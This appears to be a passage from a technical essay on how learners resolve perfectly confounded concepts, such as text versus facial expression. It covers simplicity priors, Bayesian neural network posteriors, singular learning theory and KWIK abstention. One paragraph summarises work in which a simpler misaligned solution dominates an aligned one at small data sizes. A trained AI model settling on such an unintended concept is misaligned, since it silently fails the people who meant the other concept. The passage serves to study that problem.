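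Normally that constant matters little, because it stays fixed while evidence accumulates. Under perfect confounding, no evidence ever distinguishes the concepts, so the effect of the language never shrinks. A translation program may also take hundreds of bits, far more than the gaps in the table.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language has a built-in operation for reading printed words but none for recognizing smiles. The text rule takes 10 bits, and the smile rule takes 30 because it has to define a smile. The learner then favors the text rule by about a million to one. A language with a built-in operation for smiles and none for print could reverse this. In a language with both, the two rules might have the same length, and the learner would then assign exactly 50% to each label for a smiling face marked SAD.

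Discussing their compression experiments, Marty and colleagues note that a learning algorithm's basic operations can contain arbitrary prior knowledge. The word "simplicity" can therefore hide whether an algorithm has a lot of built-in knowledge about what people tend to mean or very little.

### Weights that the data never constrain

Neural networks have continuous weights, and developers usually give each weight an independent Gaussian prior centred on zero. They rarely use a prior based on program length. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of all weight settings, weighted by posterior probability.

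In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied what such a prior does with information that is missing from the training data. They start with the pixels at the edge of images of handwritten digits, which are black in every training image. A black pixel has the value zero, so its weight has no effect on the network's output. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on that weight, and the weight's posterior is the same as its prior.

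Their second proposition extends this to any linear relation among the inputs. Suppose all training inputs satisfy

$$\sum_i c_i x^i = c_0,$$

with the constants scaled so that their squares add up to 1, and suppose the first layer's weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with variance $\alpha^2$. Then for each hidden unit, the combination

$$\sum_i c_i w_i - c_0 b$$

keeps its prior distribution, $\mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^2)$, however much data the network sees. The proof rotates the coordinates until the constant direction becomes a single input that is always zero. An independent Gaussian prior looks the same after any rotation, so the argument about black pixels applies again.

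The proposition also covers the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, the single most probable setting of the weights, which ordinary training with weight decay approximates. The MAP solution sets the unconstrained combination to zero.

In the running example, every training input satisfies $x_1 - 2x_2 = 0$, and the same argument works for the linear model. The combination $w_1 - 2w_2$ keeps its prior, while the MAP solution sets it to zero, giving $w_1 = 2w_2$, the same 2:1 ratio that gradient descent reached. Ordinary training therefore picks one point from a line of equally good solutions, all of which exact inference keeps. A learner needs this uncertainty on the decoupled input $(2,-1)$, which breaks the relation.

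Izmailov and colleagues tested the proposition with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to draw samples from the posterior. On handwritten digits, the first-layer weights did follow their prior along directions in which the training images hardly varied, while the MAP weights were close to zero there. Noise along those directions reduced the Bayesian network's accuracy but not the MAP network's. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, a Bayesian ResNet-20 was 44% accurate and the MAP solution 69%, although the Bayesian network was about five points better on ordinary photographs.

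Izmailov and colleagues consider this a failure, and for the images they tested it is. They argue that a good measure of uncertainty shouldn't indicate near-ignorance about a slightly altered image that is still easy to recognise. Turning a black corner pixel grey doesn't put any concept in doubt. But the Gaussian prior treats this change the same way as a conflict between two good predictors, because in both cases the training data left a direction unconstrained.

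The proposed remedy, a prior called EmpCov, gives the first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs vary little. It made the networks much more robust to noise. In the running example, however, it would shrink $w_1 - 2w_2$ towards zero before any labels were observed, restoring the 2:1 choice and the accompanying confidence.

They also ran one test with a perfect shortcut. Ten pixels in each training image encoded the digit's class, and these pixels were inactive in the test images.

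| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 88.7% | 48.6% |
| Ensemble of ten | 88.7% | 73.0% |
| Bayesian, Gaussian prior | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Bayesian, EmpCov prior | 87.0% | 64.4% |

With a Gaussian prior, Bayesian averaging did better than a single network on both architectures, though the convolutional ensemble did better than Bayesian averaging. Like the ensemble experiment with uncoloured digits, the test removes the shortcut instead of making it contradict the digit, so it doesn't show what the posterior would predict on a decoupled input. Izmailov and colleagues leave a deeper study of spurious correlations to future work.

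### A Gaussian prior on two features

To calculate what exact inference predicts in the running example, we give $w_1$ and $w_2$ independent Gaussian priors with the same, very large standard deviation. The margin $2w_1 + w_2$ is then almost always far from zero. If it is positive, the model fits every training example nearly perfectly, and if it is negative, the model gets them all wrong. The data therefore rule out the half of the plane where $2w_1 + w_2 < 0$ and leave the other half as it was.

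On $(2,-1)$ the logit is $2w_1 - w_2$. Among the remaining weights, the weak feature determines the answer when this is negative, which happens when

$$w_2 > 2|w_1|.$$

These weights form a wedge around the vertical axis, extending $\arctan(1/2)$ to either side. The prior is equally dense in every direction and the remaining half-plane spans an angle of $\pi$, so the strong feature determines the answer with probability

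$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan(3/4)}{\pi} \approx 70.5\%.$$

Nearly every weight setting gives its own answer a probability near 100%, so the averaged prediction is also 70.5%. After ordinary training, the linear model gave 98.4% on this input and the two-layer model gave 99.9%. Exact inference also distinguishes $(2,-1)$ from the faint but unambiguous input $(1.2, 0.6)$, which the trained linear model couldn't do. It gives the faint input nearly 100%, because any weights that fit the training data also fit a scaled-down copy of that data.

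If the prior favours the strong feature by making the weak weight's standard deviation $s$ times smaller, the wedge narrows to $\arctan\big(1/(2s)\big)$ on either side.

| Prior scale of $w_2$ relative to $w_1$ | Probability that the strong feature wins | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.5% | 0.88 bits |
| 1/10 | 96.8% | 0.20 bits |
| 1/100 | 99.7% | 0.03 bits |

A factor of 100 has about the same effect as an eight-bit gap in description length. Every row uses exact inference, the same data and the same two candidate rules. Only the prior differs, and changing it is enough to replace a useful warning of ambiguity with near-certainty.

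The width of the prior matters too. With a standard deviation of 1 and 1,000 examples, a Laplace approximation gave the strong feature about 94%. Weights large enough to fit the data well are rare under a narrow prior, and most of them rely heavily on the strong feature because it gives more margin for the same size of weight.

Even the 70.5% isn't specific to ambiguity. Add the third feature $x_3$, always 0 in training, and give its weight the same wide prior. On $(2,1,2)$, where both concepts agree, the same geometry gives

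$$1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{2}{\sqrt5} \approx 76.8\%.$$

A learner that asked about every input on which its confidence was below 80% would ask about both. It would trust $(2,1,2)$ and still doubt $(2,-1)$ only if its prior already made $x_3$ unlikely to matter. D'Angelo and Henning point out that the prior also has a large influence on a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty away from the training data.

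### How more data can favour the simpler solution

When two concepts are perfectly confounded, no example separates them, so the odds between the two exact rules never change. More data can still change the odds between the regions of a network's weights that correspond to each concept. Most weight settings near a good solution follow its rule only approximately, and more data rules out the cruder approximations. If it rules out a larger share of these settings for one concept than for the other, the posterior shifts.

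Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, describes how large this shift is. Take a small region $\mathcal{U}$ of weights around a solution $w^*$, with prior density $\varphi$ and average training loss $L_n$ on $n$ examples. Under certain conditions,

$$-\log \int_{\mathcal{U}} e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n + O_p(\log\log n).$$

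The integral is the region's posterior weight before rescaling, and the last term grows much more slowly than the others. The number $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. If the text solution and the expression solution have equal loss, the first term cancels, and the odds in favour of text grow roughly as

$$n^{\lambda_E - \lambda_T}.$$

In simple cases, $\lambda$ is half the number of directions in which the data constrain the weights. With $n$ examples, the posterior confines each such direction to a width of about $1/\sqrt n$, which shrinks the region by a factor of $\sqrt n$. If, for illustration, reading the word requires ten precisely set combinations of weights and recognising a smile requires twelve, then $\lambda$ is 5 for the word and 6 for the smile, and the odds move towards text by a factor of $n$. A thousand examples have the same effect as another ten bits of description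 length, and a million have the same effect as another twenty.

So a developer who collects more confounded data to resolve an ambiguity could make the posterior more certain of the simpler concept. This could happen even without more data. *Patterning* (2026) uses the coefficient to explain which equal-loss solutions the posterior favours, and points out that changing the data distribution changes the coefficient at each solution.

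Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, apply the theory to Turing machines. They let a universal machine make occasional mistakes when it reads a program's code, which turns the discrete set of programs into a continuous space. Two programs can give the right output on every input that occurs and still have different coefficients. The posterior increasingly favours the one with the smaller coefficient, even though the two may disagree on inputs that never occur.

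"Simple" here means having a low coefficient $\lambda$, which isn't the same as being short. For example, small errors in the code of a program with built-in error correction do little damage, so Troiani and Murfet can put a smaller upper bound on its coefficient. They also connect the coefficient with program length by showing that the Solomonoff code length for $n$ examples is at most the sum of a fixed length for describing the model, the best achievable loss, and a term of about $\lambda \log n$. But this is only an upper bound on the total, so it doesn't establish that the two measures would rank any two concepts in the same order.

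The simpler solution can even win when it fits worse. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) considers a simple, misaligned solution with a slightly higher loss than a complex, aligned one. The simple one can dominate as long as

$$n\,\Delta L < \Delta\lambda \,\log n,$$

ignoring the smaller terms. With a coefficient gap of 1 and a loss gap of 0.01 per example, the complex solution takes over at around 650 examples. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives a similar condition for reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss. Under perfect confounding $\Delta L$ is zero, so the complex solution never takes over.

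Troiani and Murfet state several conditions for the formula. The examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and the set of possible weights must be closed and bounded. The log-likelihood must be an analytic function of the weights, which roughly means that a power series describes it near every point. The prior must be smooth and positive, and all the best-fitting weights must make the same predictions on the data. Networks with ReLU units have corners in their outputs, so they don't meet the analyticity condition as stated. Murfet and Troiani mix a small chance of error into every label to avoid probabilities of exactly zero.

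They caution that the coefficient is a starting point, since the smaller terms may matter a great deal for programs. The shift isn't automatic either. In the running example with 10% label noise, the best weights of the linear model form the line $2w_1 + w_2 = \ln 9$. The data constrain one direction at every point on that line, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 everywhere and the odds between the features don't drift towards the simpler one as $n$ grows. For the odds to shift in a real network, the solutions for the two concepts would need different coefficients, and no one has measured whether they differ for anything like HappyFaces.

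### Do trained networks resemble posterior samples?

Taylor and colleagues hoped that Bayesian classifiers could identify important ambiguities in their training data. In the tank story, a classifier might have a variable $L$ for how much light levels matter to the label. If the data leave $L$ undetermined, the classifier automatically becomes uncertain about images whose label depends on it. They write that "the trick is having the right variables" and computing the posterior efficiently, which they call quite difficult in practice. They ask for more work on when Bayesian classifiers would identify the important ambiguities.

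The calculations above partly answer that. The right variables are necessary, but they also need comparable prior weight. The linear model has the right variables, since $w_1$ and $w_2$ correspond exactly to the two concepts, but its confidence still ranged from 70.5% to 99.7%. Solomonoff's prior can't lack a variable because it includes every computable rule, yet a ten-bit gap still produces 99.9% confidence.

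Other work suggests that ordinary networks may already behave much like Bayesian learners. Mingard and colleagues (2021, 2025) present evidence that trained networks resemble samples from a posterior that favours simple functions. Scimeca and colleagues similarly think their networks prefer colour because more weight settings produce a network that relies on it, and they connect this explanation to an earlier theory of why networks generalise well.

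If that is right, exact inference would be a poor detector of ambiguity. A cue used by nearly all the weight settings that fit the training data also receives nearly all the posterior probability under a broad prior. Nearly every sample would therefore follow colour, and even the exact posterior average would be about as confident as a single trained network.

But the resemblance can't be exact. Izmailov and colleagues' posterior samples were noisy along directions that the data didn't constrain, while their trained networks had weights near zero there. They attribute the near-zero weights mainly to explicit regularisation, without which those weights would stay at their initial values. Predictions on decoupled inputs often depend on these directions.

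The two-layer model of the running example shows how far apart training and sampling can be. It uses $u_1^2$ and $u_2^2$ as its effective weights, which are never negative, so practically every draw from a wide Gaussian prior fits the data. The strong feature determines the label of $(2,-1)$ when $2u_1^2 > u_2^2$, which has probability

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt2 \approx 60.8\%.$$

About 39% of posterior samples therefore follow the weak feature. With gradient descent from random Gaussian starting weights of scale 0.01, only about 0.3% of runs would follow it by the time training confidence reaches 99.9%. Nearly all of the preference comes from the path that training takes, and an exact Bayesian calculation for the same model would remove that part.

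This model has only two weights, so it doesn't refute the resemblance, for which the evidence comes from much larger networks. But it does mean that to predict whether exact inference would reveal an ambiguity, we have to know where the network's preference for simple solutions comes from. Exact inference has the same preference if simple solutions take up most of the weight space, but it could reveal the alternative if gradient descent merely reaches the simple solutions first.

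### Is the confidence justified?

A defender of the simplicity prior can reply that 99.9% confidence is justified and that the remaining ambiguity is too small to be worth reporting. If intended concepts are distributed according to the prior, people will mean the longer rule in about one of every thousand tasks where two competing rules differ by ten bits. A learner that is 99.9% confident in the shorter rule would be calibrated across those tasks, and asking the labellers which rule they meant in every task would mostly waste their time.

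The reply is mathematically valid, but it assumes that labellers draw their intentions from a distribution over short programs, and they don't. They mean tanks, smiles and diseases because they care about those things. People also tend to collect labelled examples when they can't write down a short rule. Somebody who wanted to sort photographs by brightness could write one line of code instead.

A wrong prior makes predictions much worse here. Suppose a simple concept and one that is ten bits longer are perfectly confounded, and people mean the longer one in 10% of such cases. On decoupled inputs, a learner with 99.9% confidence in the simple concept then has an average log loss of 1.00 bits, no better than always answering 50%. A learner that gave the longer concept 10% would average 0.47 bits. Ordinary data can't correct the mistake, because under perfect confounding the posterior odds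 stay equal to the prior odds.

*A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) reverses the preference for simplicity. It observes that all shortcuts are simple, although nobody can be sure what is a shortcut, and argues for a limit on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. A network that classifies horses by green backgrounds has found a solution that is too easy to trust. Distrusting simple solutions makes sense when a task is known to be hard, but many intended concepts are simple too. A prior that penalised simplicity by ten bits would put 99.9% of the weight on the complex concept, resolving the ambiguity just as silently in the other direction. Inference can report the ambiguity only if the prior leaves both concepts with substantial weight.

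One could try to learn such a prior, for example from a record of past tasks and what the labellers turned out to mean. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) provides a framework for stating this kind of question precisely. Its learner sees a limited number of proxies, each with its own loss, distribution of examples and threshold for acceptable loss, and has to do well on a broader family of them. The guarantees depend on how well that family represents the intended objective, and on assumptions that connect the proxies the learner has seen with the rest. A learner could use this approach to find out how often people who label faces mean the expression, but somebody would still have to decide which past tasks count as similar.

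A less drastic option is to keep the simplicity prior and change the rule for when to ask. A fixed 5% threshold doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. If a mistake is 10,000 times as bad as asking a question, even a 0.1% chance of a mistake justifies asking. This works well when the gap is moderate and mistakes are serious. With a gap of twenty bits, a mistake would have to be about a million times as bad as asking, and a learner with such a low threshold would also have to take many far-fetched hypotheses seriously.

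### Abstaining whenever a plausible hypothesis dissents

"Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning abstains whenever plausible hypotheses disagree, without weighing them against each other. If those hypotheses include both the text rule and the expression rule, it abstains on a smiling face marked SAD, whether one rule is simpler than the other by one bit or by fifty.

The difference from Bayesian inference is clearest on the first decoupled input. Assume that the labeller meant the complex concept and that labels are always right. With a gap of twenty bits, a Bayesian learner gives the wrong answer and is nearly certain of it. If somebody corrects it, it gets every later input of this kind right. A KWIK learner asks one question and makes no mistake. This is an advantage where a single error would be serious, which is the case Taylor and colleagues have in mind. The KWIK guarantee also holds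 for new inputs from outside the training distribution.

A KWIK learner may need to ask many questions. When labels are always right, each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with $N$ hypotheses asks at most $N - 1$ questions. A learner with two hypotheses asks at most one, but a learner that treated every string of twenty bits as a plausible rule would start with about a million hypotheses and could ask nearly a million questions. An active learner, which chooses its own questions, might need far fewer by picking images on which the remaining hypotheses split evenly, since twenty such questions reduce a million hypotheses to one. A KWIK learner can't pick its images because it has to handle inputs in the order they arrive.

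If no hypothesis on the list is correct, the guarantee fails, because all of them may predict the same wrong answer, which the learner will then give without requesting a label. Taylor and colleagues mention a variant, agnostic KWIK learning, that tolerates some of these cases. Even for linear hypotheses, however, the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of features, so twenty features could again require about a million labels.

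A compromise would be to use the prior only to decide which hypotheses are plausible, then have the learner ask whenever those hypotheses disagree. Suppose the expression rule is twenty bits longer than the text rule, and "follow the text, except for people in green hats" is only fifteen bits longer. No plausibility cut-off can then keep the expression rule and exclude the rule about green hats. Keeping the expression rule also means keeping thousands of similar exceptions, so the learner will ask about nearly every unusual image.

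Description length can't separate the two because it measures how hard a rule is to write down, not how likely a person is to mean it. People often want to know whether someone in a photograph is happy, and hardly anyone would label photographs by text with an exception for green hats. A KWIK learner with a short list of concepts that people use would ask about the smiling face marked SAD and not about the hats, but the labelled images don't contain the knowledge needed to write that list.
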